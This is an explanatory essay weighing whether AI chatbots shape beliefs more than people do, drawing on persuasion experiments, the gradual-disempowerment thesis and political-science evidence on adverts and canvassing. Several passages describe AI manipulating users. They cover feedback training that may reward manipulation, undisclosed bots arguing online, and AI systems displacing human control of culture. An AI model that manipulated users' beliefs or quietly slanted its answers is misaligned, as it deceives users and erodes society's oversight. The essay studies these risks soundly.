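# Whether AI Systems Shape What People Believe More Than Other People Do

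## What it would mean for AI to shape beliefs more than people do

Most of what people believe about crime, vaccines or foreign wars comes from parents, friends, teachers, journalists, campaigners and officials, because hardly anyone can check such matters alone. Within a few years, artificial intelligence (AI) has become another source. People ask it questions they would once have asked a friend or a search engine, and some political campaigns use it to exchange messages with voters. Researchers disagree about whether AI shapes beliefs more than people do, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they measure different things but call them by the same name.

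### Chatbots, AI-written text and feed ranking

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how companies make one. During pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of examples through the model, much of it human writing from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal settings whenever it predicts badly. During post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by having people judge sample answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. The company then builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with those additions. People call products like ChatGPT "chatbots".

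AI can influence people through conversation or through the text it writes. People who worry about AI influence often picture a conversation, in which a chatbot answers one person's questions and responds to their specific objections. But a language model may also have written a campaign email, product review or social media post that appears under a person's name. The reader cannot question that text and may not know that AI was involved. Evidence about one form of influence does not carry over to the other. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI had a significantly larger immediate effect on people's views than a fixed message written by an AI.

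Here "AI" means chatbots and other language models. Feed ranking, the automatic choice and ordering of the posts a social media user sees, is treated separately. It is also AI in the technical sense, but it affects beliefs only by making posts more or less visible, and people may have written all of those posts. Counting it would be defensible, and would mean that AI influenced a great deal of public opinion before the first chatbot came out, but that would be a different question.

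Some cases involve both conversation with an AI and exposure to AI-written text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mention that social media users now summon chatbots into public political arguments. The chatbot's reply is part of a conversation for the user who asked, but everyone else just comes across it while scrolling.

### Four factors multiplied together

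A persuasive message does nothing to people who never see it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: a voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. Most experiments on AI skip the receiving, because the researchers put the message in front of every participant. Each step has two parts, which gives a rough formula for the total influence of any source, human or machine:

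*total influence = people reached × exposures per person × persuasive effect per exposure × persistence*

An exposure is one occasion on which a person sees or hears a message from a source or has a conversation with it. The source's reach consists of the number of people it reaches and the number of exposures per person. Its persuasive effect is the average change in a belief or attitude that one exposure causes, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

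Persistence is the share of an initial effect that remains after a stated time, so any persistence figure should include that time. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, the effect was 0.206 points. Persistence was therefore about 57 per cent at five weeks, but this does not establish how much of the effect would remain at five months.

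An example with invented numbers shows how the factors trade off. Suppose a chatbot has one political conversation with each of a million people, moves them 10 points on average, and a fifth of the change lasts a month. The lasting effect is 2 million person-points, where one person-point is one person moved by one point. A television advert moves people only half a point per viewing, but 20 million people see it ten times each. If a fifth of that change also lasts, the total is 20 million person-points. The chatbot therefore has a tenth of the advert's total influence, even though one conversation has twenty times the effect of one viewing.

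Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the total influence of digital content depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Since total influence is reach multiplied by persuasiveness, the larger differences in reach mostly determine which source has more influence. The argument is about content such as political advertising, misinformation and AI-generated propaganda. It could fit chatbots less well, since people choose to open them and come back.

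### What the product leaves out

The tenth exposure probably adds less than the first, but the formula counts them equally. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on partisan news in which a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing. It also reports an attempt to measure how the effect builds up over repeated exposures, using articles for and against legalising marijuana, with 7,393 respondents in the first of three survey waves. It concludes that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of participants. So nobody knows precisely how much to multiply the effect of one conversation by when a person talks to a chatbot every day for a year.

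As a counterargument, *The Paradox of Small Effects* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that careful studies tend to find that a single advert, broadcast or roommate barely changes anyone's attitudes, yet attitudes to religion, race, sex and family size differ hugely between countries and between generations. Genes change too slowly to explain these differences, and economic circumstances don't explain them either, because migrants typically keep their attitudes for decades after their circumstances have changed. Cunningham's explanation is that people are shaped by millions of tiny influences, many of which pass from one person to the next.

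He adds that attitudes may follow the average of what a person takes in. Someone who sees a thousand messages a month will hardly notice one more, since it shifts the average by about a thousandth, but replacing all thousand could shift the average to anything. If that is right, a source could have a very small effect in an experiment and a very large one once it supplies most of what people read and hear. The useful measure would then be the source's share of everything a person takes in, which a count of exposures does not provide.

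Influences also have a direction, which the product leaves out. If two rival parties each use AI to move the same voters by five points, one to the left and one to the right, each has a large total effect, but the voters end where they began. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the effect of any single source. If one widely used chatbot instead answers a question with the same slight lean for everyone who asks, each answer has little effect, but the effects add up because nothing in the chatbot's own output offsets them. Comparing the total influence of AI with that of people therefore requires giving each effect a plus or minus sign before adding them.

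An AI's effect also depends on what the person would have read, heard or believed without it. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) compares this with medicine, where a drug can beat a placebo and still do worse than the existing treatment. In one of its examples, an experiment on loneliness, participants spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, an early language model, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or alone with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. GPT-3 therefore helped compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with the stranger.

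How much a chatbot adds to persuasion depends on what it replaces. A chatbot that moves a voter nine points adds only three if it replaces a canvasser who would have moved the same voter six, but it adds all nine if the campaign would otherwise never have reached that voter. Which case is typical depends on facts about daily life that experiments do not supply, and Hackenburg and colleagues list how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion among the open research questions. The baseline also changes once chatbots are everywhere because, as Tappin points out, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

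The same gap appears in the European Union's AI Act. The Act forbids certain manipulative systems that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but as far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means.

### How researchers measure a single conversation

Of the four factors, experimenters have studied the persuasive effect per exposure most closely, usually with the same method. In a hypothetical example, 400 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and their average is 50. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. The other half, the control group, have a conversation about an unrelated topic such as houseplants. When everyone rates the statement again, the average is 61 in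 the first group and 52 in the control group.

The control group talked about houseplants, not traffic, so its two-point rise must come from something other than persuasion, such as thinking about the question twice. The researchers subtract that rise, which leaves a persuasive effect of 61 − 52 = 9 points. The subtraction is fair because people were sorted at random, so the two groups differed only by chance before the conversations. The nine points are an average, which could mean that everyone moved by nine, or that one person in five moved by 45 and the rest did not move.

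Hackenburg and colleagues added a comparison with people to this design. Some participants talked with a human persuader through the same chat window, and the researchers did not tell anyone which kind of partner they had. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, used the design to test whether disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. Its researchers chose policy issues on which an earlier study had found relatively strong effects. That makes sense for testing disclosure, but the average effect on those issues is a poor guide to the average effect across all issues.

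In all these experiments, somebody told the AI which side to argue. They therefore did not measure unprompted influence, the belief change that an AI causes when nobody has instructed it to persuade, and a large effect under instruction does not show that ordinary use has a large effect too. A change in someone's rating also does not show a change in their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour. The change in rating may also fade, or partly reflect what participants think the researchers want.

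### Who did the influencing

The 200 people who discussed the driving charge read only arguments that the chatbot produced. But the researchers picked the side it argued, a company trained the model and determined what it would argue, and many people wrote the text it learned from. If any of these contributions had been missing, the result would have been different, so it can be attributed to both the AI and people.

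One way to work out how much of a change in opinion to attribute to the AI, and how much to the people instructing it, is to change one factor at a time. If researchers tell the chatbot to argue the opposite side, opinion should move the other way, which would show that the researchers set the direction. If they give the same instruction to a person instead, opinion may move the same way but by a different amount, and that difference is the AI's contribution. In the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran on policy issues, people decided which side the AI or human persuader would argue before any conversation began. Those experiments can therefore show how much AI moves opinion compared with people, but not whether AI chooses the direction.

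The source of influence is harder to identify in ordinary use. If a chatbot gives a slanted answer about whether immigration lowers wages, and no campaign has told it to take a side, the slant may come from the training text, the preferences of the people who rated sample answers, the company's instructions or the wording of the question, and possibly nobody chose it. Bengio and colleagues report that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating their users, even if no developer set out to build a manipulative product.

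Even when a person clearly made the choice, it matters who that person was. Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish those who use persuasive AI from those who supply it. If only one campaign has the best model, that campaign has the advantage. If its rival has the model too, the advantage may pass to the company behind it, which can decide which positions the model will argue for.

### Three readings of the question

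The claim that AI shapes beliefs more than people do can mean that in a single conversation about one issue, lasting say fifteen minutes, an AI changes a person's view more than a human persuader would. This claim concerns only the persuasive effect, and an experiment with a human comparison group can test it, at least for the kinds of people and conversation studied.

The question can also be about total influence today, that is, whether people's present beliefs owe more to AI than to friends, families, news media, campaigns and schools. The answer depends on all four factors, along with the signs and the counterfactuals, and no single experiment will settle it. A person can consistently hold that AI shapes beliefs much more than a human does in a single conversation and that its share of the total is still small.

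The question can also be about who decides the direction in which beliefs move, and whether a society can notice, contest and correct that movement. The answer does not depend on AI being more persuasive than people. People can identify and oppose a campaign that uses a very persuasive chatbot, but they may not notice a slight lean in the answers that millions of people get from AI every day, and it could continue for years before anyone thought to measure it.

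## The view that AI is displacing people as the source of beliefs

An idea lasts only if someone thinks of it, someone repeats it, and enough other people find it worth keeping. Some writers believe that AI is taking over all three tasks, and that people will lose control over what they collectively believe as this happens. These writers are mainly asking what happens to a society's beliefs once people no longer do most of the writing, talking and choosing, rather than how many points a chatbot can move a voter in one conversation.

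### Two predictions from 2023

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the case to a wide public in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which The Economist first published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The "operating system" is language. Harari argues that human rights, gods and money exist because people tell stories and write laws about them, so a machine that handles language well can affect all of them. Unlike the printing press and radio, which spread ideas that people had already had, AI can come up with new ones. Harari therefore thinks it could end the "human-dominated part" of history.

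Harari describes several ways this could affect an ordinary person. Someone might argue about abortion online without realizing that the other party is a bot, which has no opinions to change but can keep refining its messages. Someone else might grow attached to a chatbot and adopt its opinions. Or people might take all their questions to one AI adviser, an "oracle", and stop reading newspapers. The essay offers little evidence. Its main case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after he claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari asks what else a chatbot could lead people to do if it can lead a man to risk his job. The question is fair, but one case doesn't show how common such attachment is.

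Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a narrower prediction that October. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence, and said this could lead to "some very strange outcomes", which he did not explain (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). His prediction concerns only how persuasive an exposure is, not how many people are reached or how long the effect lasts.

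By 2025 Altman's worry had moved closer to Harari's oracle. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary. He also told Cowen that users had consistently named ChatGPT as the big-company technology product they trusted most, even when it made many more mistakes. This is a chief executive's account of his own product, but if he is right, people may treat AI as an oracle before it is reliable.

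### Why ideas have had to suit people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism by which beliefs could go wrong merely because machines supply them, which neither prediction explains. The paper argues more generally that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power, because companies, governments and individuals keep finding that AI does one more task better or more cheaply than a person. It counts beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture, and borrows from the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas compete and some spread further than others.

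Some ideas, such as recipes, craft techniques and currency, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. But until now both kinds have needed human hosts. Communities with useful ideas tended to prosper, and their ideas spread with them. Harmful ideas could do only limited damage, because a community they ruined would lose out to its rivals. For example, a sect that forbade its members to grow food would not last long.

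Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail and admit that it has never been a good one. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and moderating what others publish. The authors argue that the unplanned protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a culture without it.

### What happens when AI takes over each role

Earlier technologies changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to produce them and take them in. AI could in principle do all of this. It already writes songs, stories and essays, suggests phrases to people who write their own, and passes ideas on in conversation. As companies and users let it choose what people see, it also helps select which ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect a growing share of communication to go directly from one AI to another.

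They give several reasons people would go along with this without being fooled. Few people have friends with limitless patience and affection, and a chatbot can supply something like both at any hour. AI-made content is cheap and can be tailored to each reader, which may matter more than whether the best human work is better. Societies have also spent decades learning to be wary of spam and social media, but have had little time to develop similar habits (the paper's term is cultural "antibodies") against deepfakes or charming artificial companions. Finally, once enough conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who avoid it will be at a disadvantage, much like people who go to court without a lawyer.

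On this view, if AI systems create, spread and choose cultural material, an idea is more likely to survive when they can easily understand and transmit it, or when it benefits them. Ideas that suit the companies behind the systems may also do better. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the biggest social media sites, and that such companies have a financial motive to make the public comfortable with AI replacing people.

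Kulveit and colleagues' early example of machine-friendly culture is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and that text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B. They say that the harm was small, but they see Sydney as a strain of culture that persists partly because machines reproduce it readily. The example is weaker than it looks, because Sydney became famous through users and journalists who found it fascinating and chose to spread it.

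AI could also speed up cultural change even if only people chose which ideas to spread. A group that wants to spread a conspiracy theory could generate thousands of versions, see which ones people share, and refine those. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such groups would find weak points in human psychology faster than societies could learn to protect them.

AI's influence on beliefs depends a good deal on whether it selects ideas or only writes them. If AI writes a million stories and people decide which to repeat, an idea still has to appeal to people, and one that ruins its believers will run out of them. That limit disappears only if AI systems also do much of the choosing and passing on, so that a sect's doctrine can keep circulating after its first members have starved. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI would have to replace people in consuming culture as well as in producing it,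 but they give far more examples of production.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before, or better, while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Similarly, human culture might flourish while AI systems explain the news and produce most of what people read and watch. Human writers might keep a niche, direct AI systems, or learn to write what AI systems tend to recommend.

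The authors do not think this outcome is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to change course if a harmful idea took hold. A relatively disempowered public could therefore be better informed than today's, so evidence that chatbots make beliefs more accurate would not resolve the concern about control.

In absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture at all. Culture might develop too fast for anyone to understand, or it might work against people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues imagine networks of AI systems waging ideological battles in which most people are only a resource. Ideologies hostile to people have always needed people to keep them going, but in this scenario AI systems could do that instead.

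Culture affects what people buy, which jobs they respect and how they vote. If people get used to taking personal advice from AI, they may object less when employers replace human advisers with it. The companies that sell the systems would then earn more and could spend the money on advertising, lobbying or media outlets, which would make replacement seem more normal and laws against it harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues describe such links in every direction between culture, the economy and the state, and note that nothing about the links favours human interests. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to influence both public attitudes and policy.

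Governments could regulate AI-made culture, but the paper argues that this may only move the problem, since a state that could decide what AI may tell people would have great power over how citizens understand the world. That is a reason to be careful about who regulates and how, but it does not establish that regulation would leave people with less control than no regulation.

### A loss that people might not notice

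People usually notice when they lose a job, and citizens can often tell when their votes stop counting. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural loss is hard to notice because culture forms the preferences by which people judge it. If AI gradually changed those preferences, people would just feel that they wanted different things. A child who grows up with an endlessly patient artificial friend might find human friends tiresome and, if asked years later whether she had lost anything, would sincerely say no.

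Sahoo uses "memetic capture" for a process in which AI displaces people from producing, choosing, transmitting and contesting ideas. In this process, culture also stops primarily serving human flourishing, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened. He concludes that governments cannot rely on elections, boycotts or public consultations to correct it, because these all depend on somebody feeling that something is wrong. He wants citizens' assemblies to review new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them. He also thinks the wider process begins in culture, since people govern the economy and the state using the values they get from culture.

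This argument is hard to test because almost any evidence can be made to fit it. If people complain about AI's place in their lives, that can be read as resistance to displacement, and if they are happy with it, as a sign that the displacement is complete. Nobody chooses the culture that first formed their values, so a change in values is not a loss simply because it came from outside. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that preferences are largely cultural, and mention that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They answer that one can still examine how a culture affects the welfare of its members. Researchers could, for example, track loneliness, health or knowledge without relying on whether people say they mind the change.

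Sahoo suggests measuring displacement itself. His index is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular content people make, how much of the choosing of content they oversee, how much of their social interaction is with other people, and how varied AI-made culture is. The score for production is

*production score = 1 − (the weighted average of AI's share of attention in each field)*

If a country gives news and music equal weight, and AI-made material takes 20 per cent of the attention people give to news and 60 per cent of the attention they give to music, the weighted average is 40 per cent and the score is 0.6. The index could reveal a trend that people had stopped noticing, but it measures replacement rather than influence. If a country switched to AI-made dance music, its score would fall even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

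Sahoo adds that the danger is no longer speculative, because social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The works he cites in support are from 2014, too early to cover most of the decade he describes. Even good evidence about feed ranking would apply only to how AI selects ideas, not to how it produces them or discusses them with people.

### The objection that people will fight back

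Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI treat the public as onlookers. In these scenarios, each change makes the next one easier and nobody resists. He thinks this is poor sociology because people act on what they believe a technology will do, often before it does it. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect AI to take control from them, they may organise to prevent it, which would make the prediction false. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life, caused by the expectation of transformative AI and strong enough to redirect the technology.

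Jedlička names several sources of such resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. According to the psychological theory of reactance, people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it, so a chatbot that seems to run someone's life may provoke rebellion as well as attachment. Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and already govern AI differently.

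*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a less passive public than he suggests. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and cultural antibodies, and believe intervention is still possible. They expect these forces to be too weak or too slow if nobody strengthens them. A defender can add that resistance has worked best when the powerful needed the people resisting. A strike is effective because the employer needs the workers, and AI might remove that need. Sahoo's distinction also helps the defence. Machine-breakers and striking writers were resisting the loss of their livelihoods, which people notice, so their protests do not show that anyone would notice a slow change in their own values.

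That defence is strongest late in the process, after people have lost their leverage, whereas Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, while employers, politicians and AI companies still need workers, voters and customers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, but neither paper estimates how fast culture is changing or how fast societies adapt. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have before.

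Differences between countries' rules are a harder objection for defenders of this view to answer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that refuse AI will fall behind those that adopt it. That is plausible for armies and factories, but it is much less clear why a country would fall behind militarily or economically because its citizens preferred novels and news by human authors, although AI-made content does cross borders easily.

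### The facts on which the view depends

Superhuman persuasion would speed up displacement, but the view could be correct without it. The view depends on most of the following claims being true, and evidence could support or undermine each of them.

- AI supplies a large and growing share of what people read, hear and discuss, and does so in place of people. If someone asks a chatbot about a news story and then talks it over with the same friends as before, the chatbot has joined her sources without displacing any.
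- AI increasingly decides which ideas reach people, as well as writing them.
- What people take from AI changes their beliefs, and the changes either last or recur often enough to build up.
- The changes have a common direction, or favour particular companies or governments, so that they do not cancel out. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about the speed of change does not depend on this.
- People adapt more slowly than AI-made culture changes. Growing distrust of chatbots, successful regulation or a lasting preference for human sources would count against this.
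- The loss is hard to reverse. This is the least tested of the claims, because nobody has yet observed a society that handed most of its culture to AI and then tried to take it back.

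## The view that AI changes few minds

Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet most careful studies find that political advertising hardly changes how people vote. Simon and Altay (2025) cite both facts in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI's role in recent elections. Political scientists who know this evidence tend to doubt that chatbots will be much more persuasive. If they are right, AI could write much of what people read without changing many of their beliefs, because people would ignore or resist it as they do most of what other people write.

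Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They expect most people to keep following little political news however common AI becomes, and lasting changes of opinion across a whole population to remain difficult. They think AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, so someone who skips the politics pages today will not start asking a chatbot about pension reform. This forecast depends on chatbots working much like the older media that political scientists have studied.

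The same authors expect larger effects in two areas. AI makes it cheaper to produce content and monitor people, which helps groups that previously lacked the staff to do so. Governments that control AI development could also build their preferred account of events into the technology.

### A message has to reach people before it can convince them

Much of this scepticism goes back to John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the source of the idea that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Receiving a message means taking it in as well as coming across it. As a formula:

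*chance of a change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received*

People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they also know enough to notice when one conflicts with their existing commitments, and they reject it. People who pay little attention might accept more of the messages they receive, but they receive very few.

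Suppose, with invented numbers, that inattentive people have a 10 per cent chance of receiving a message and a 50 per cent chance of then accepting it, so 5 per cent of them change their minds. Very attentive people have chances of 90 and 5 per cent, so 4.5 per cent change. People in between, with chances of 50 and 30 per cent, change most, at 15 per cent. Better writing can raise only the chance of acceptance, so even an irresistible message would change the minds of at most the 10 per cent of inattentive people who receive it.

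### Demand for false stories, and the 2024 elections

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply similar reasoning to false content in *Misinformation reloaded?* AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but people would consume many more of them only if they were scarce, or if many people wanted false stories they could not find. The authors see no evidence of either. False stories are already free and plentiful, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very few, while a small and very active minority consumes most of them. These people have the same access to reliable news as everyone else, but they are more likely to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Similarly, people everywhere can find conspiracy theories online, but the theories are more popular in more corrupt countries.

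Researchers who hold this view also answer the worry that AI will make false stories more convincing. They point out that journalists can use AI too, and that people read far more reliable news than false news. For AI to tip the balance, they argue, it would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable content.

I find the argument about demand convincing for fake articles but much less so for chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot whether immigration lowers wages wants an answer, but she has not asked for whatever slant the answer may have. Simon, Altay and Mercier largely set aside the errors chatbots make when answering questions, and they called it speculative that a chatbot might befriend people and then mislead them. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with competitive media.

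Simon and Altay's later review covers the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Commentators had predicted that AI would disrupt these elections. They conclude that AI's influence was small compared with that of familiar causes, such as politicians' willingness to lie. Simon and Altay argue that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, so a flood of AI-made text from unknown accounts has little effect. For example, a blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because people rely on the BBC to check it.

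People are not especially gullible either. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and are more likely to disbelieve true news than to believe false news. Fact-checks do reliably reduce false beliefs, but they have a negligible effect on how people feel about candidates or intend to vote. A chatbot could likewise change what people believe about the facts without changing their politics, and a study that measured only votes would miss that change.

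Both this review and the paper by Nyhan and colleagues predate the American midterm elections of November 2026. The review relied on a 2024 survey in which only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news and 27 per cent trusted it for this. By August 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that millions of people were using chatbots to find or create election information. AI's small role in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about its role now.

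### Adverts and campaign visits

The sceptics' best evidence comes from research on human persuasion. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned participants to watch either one or two campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then asked them how favourably they viewed the candidates and how they intended to vote.

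The campaign adverts moved opinions of the candidate in the intended direction by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Large effects on some voters, or in some weeks, could offset each other in these averages, so the researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, attack adverts with positive ones, and closely contested states with safe ones. They found little difference. The most successful weekly test moved opinions by only 0.432 points on the five-point scale, according to a later *Errata* that corrected several numbers in the paper without changing its conclusions.

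These effects come from one or two viewings. Simon and Altay also discuss an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, or roughly three a day. The effect was still minimal. This is some evidence against the idea that tiny influences add up to large ones, but it does not rule it out, because three adverts a day are a small part of what a person sees, and Cunningham's argument was about a source that supplies most of it.

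Campaign workers on the doorstep, unlike adverts, can respond to voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine original studies. In most of the nine, a canvassing organisation first invited voters to take online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters and either argued for a candidate or delivered an unrelated message. Later surveys asked the voters whom they supported. Because the surveys seemed to have nothing to do with the visit, voters had little reason to give the answer the canvasser wanted.

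Personal contact in the last two months before a general election moved vote choice by an average of 0.58 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 1.66, so the effect could well be zero. For post, leaflets, television and online adverts, the average was 0.28 points, and its interval also includes zero. The researchers picked at random which voters got a visit, and the other side did not know whom they had picked, so rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain these results.

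Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by autumn voters have already heard all the arguments they care to remember, and most of them use the party label to decide how to vote. The exceptions they report fit this explanation. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where every candidate belonged to the same party, a canvasser's visit raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio in 2016, visits in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points at first, but the effect had disappeared by election day. The same visits had no detectable effect on the presidential race even at first.

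Campaigns can do somewhat better by finding out who is persuadable. In a research summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how one organisation ran experiments early in a campaign, identified the groups that responded, and sent its canvassers to them. In the presidential race in one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

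### Longer conversations, partisan television and family

Some doorstep conversations have had lasting effects. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, studied conversations of about ten minutes between 56 canvassers and 501 voters in Miami. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later.

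*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by the same researchers, tested this kind of conversation on a larger scale, in three experiments with 6,869 voters. One experiment compared two kinds of conversation about undocumented immigrants. Arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and did not judge them, exclusionary attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, which would be two points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The change was small but unusually durable, lasting at least four months.

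People may watch the same news channel for years, whereas a visit lasts minutes. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compares American towns where cable companies introduced Fox News early with similar towns that did not yet have it. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with the channel. Because only some residents watched, the effect on each viewer must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel convinced 3 to 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

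Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different natural experiment, the position of channels in the cable line-up. A channel's position affects how much people watch it but is unrelated to the local characteristics that predict how people vote. Among viewers whom the position led to watch an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. They also built a model in which slanted news changes viewers' politics and viewers then choose more of the news they agree with. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the model implies that removing Fox News in 2000 would have lowered the Republican share in the average county by 1 to 2 per cent. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a channel could shift vote shares by up to 6 or 7 per cent in later years. These two estimates are less certain than the 0.3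 points because they depend on the model as well as the natural experiment.

The influence of family and friends is harder to study because researchers can't assign people different parents. Children often share their parents' politics, but they usually share their neighbourhood, income and genes too. Nickerson (2008) isolated one part of this influence in *Is Voting Contagious?* Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door a message about either voting or recycling. In households that heard about voting, about 60 per cent of the increase in turnout passed to the person who had not come to the door. That is a large social effect, but on whether people vote rather than what they believe. Single relationships may change opinions less, since Cunningham found that careful studies of roommates show hardly any change in attitudes.

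### Which of these results can be compared

| Source of influence | Measured effect | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two presidential adverts (Coppock and colleagues) | 1.2 points out of 100 on opinion of a candidate; 0.7 percentage points on voting intention, not distinguishable from zero | Straight after viewing |
| Personal contact in the last two months of a general election (Kalla and Broockman) | 0.58 percentage points on vote choice, not distinguishable from zero | Within two months of election day |
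| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race (Kalla and Broockman) | About 6 percentage points, then none | Soon after the visit, then near election day |
| Canvassing in a Philadelphia primary (Kalla and Broockman) | About 11 percentage points | A week later |
| Conversations with an exchange of stories (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) | 0.08 standard deviations on exclusionary attitudes | Up to at least four months later |
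| Fox News becoming available in a town (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points on Republican vote share, across viewers and non-viewers | At the 2000 election |
| An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week (Martin and Yurukoglu) | 0.3 percentage points on Republican vote share, among those viewers | At elections |
| A housemate who hears a message about voting (Nickerson) | About 60 per cent of the rise in turnout passes on | At the election |

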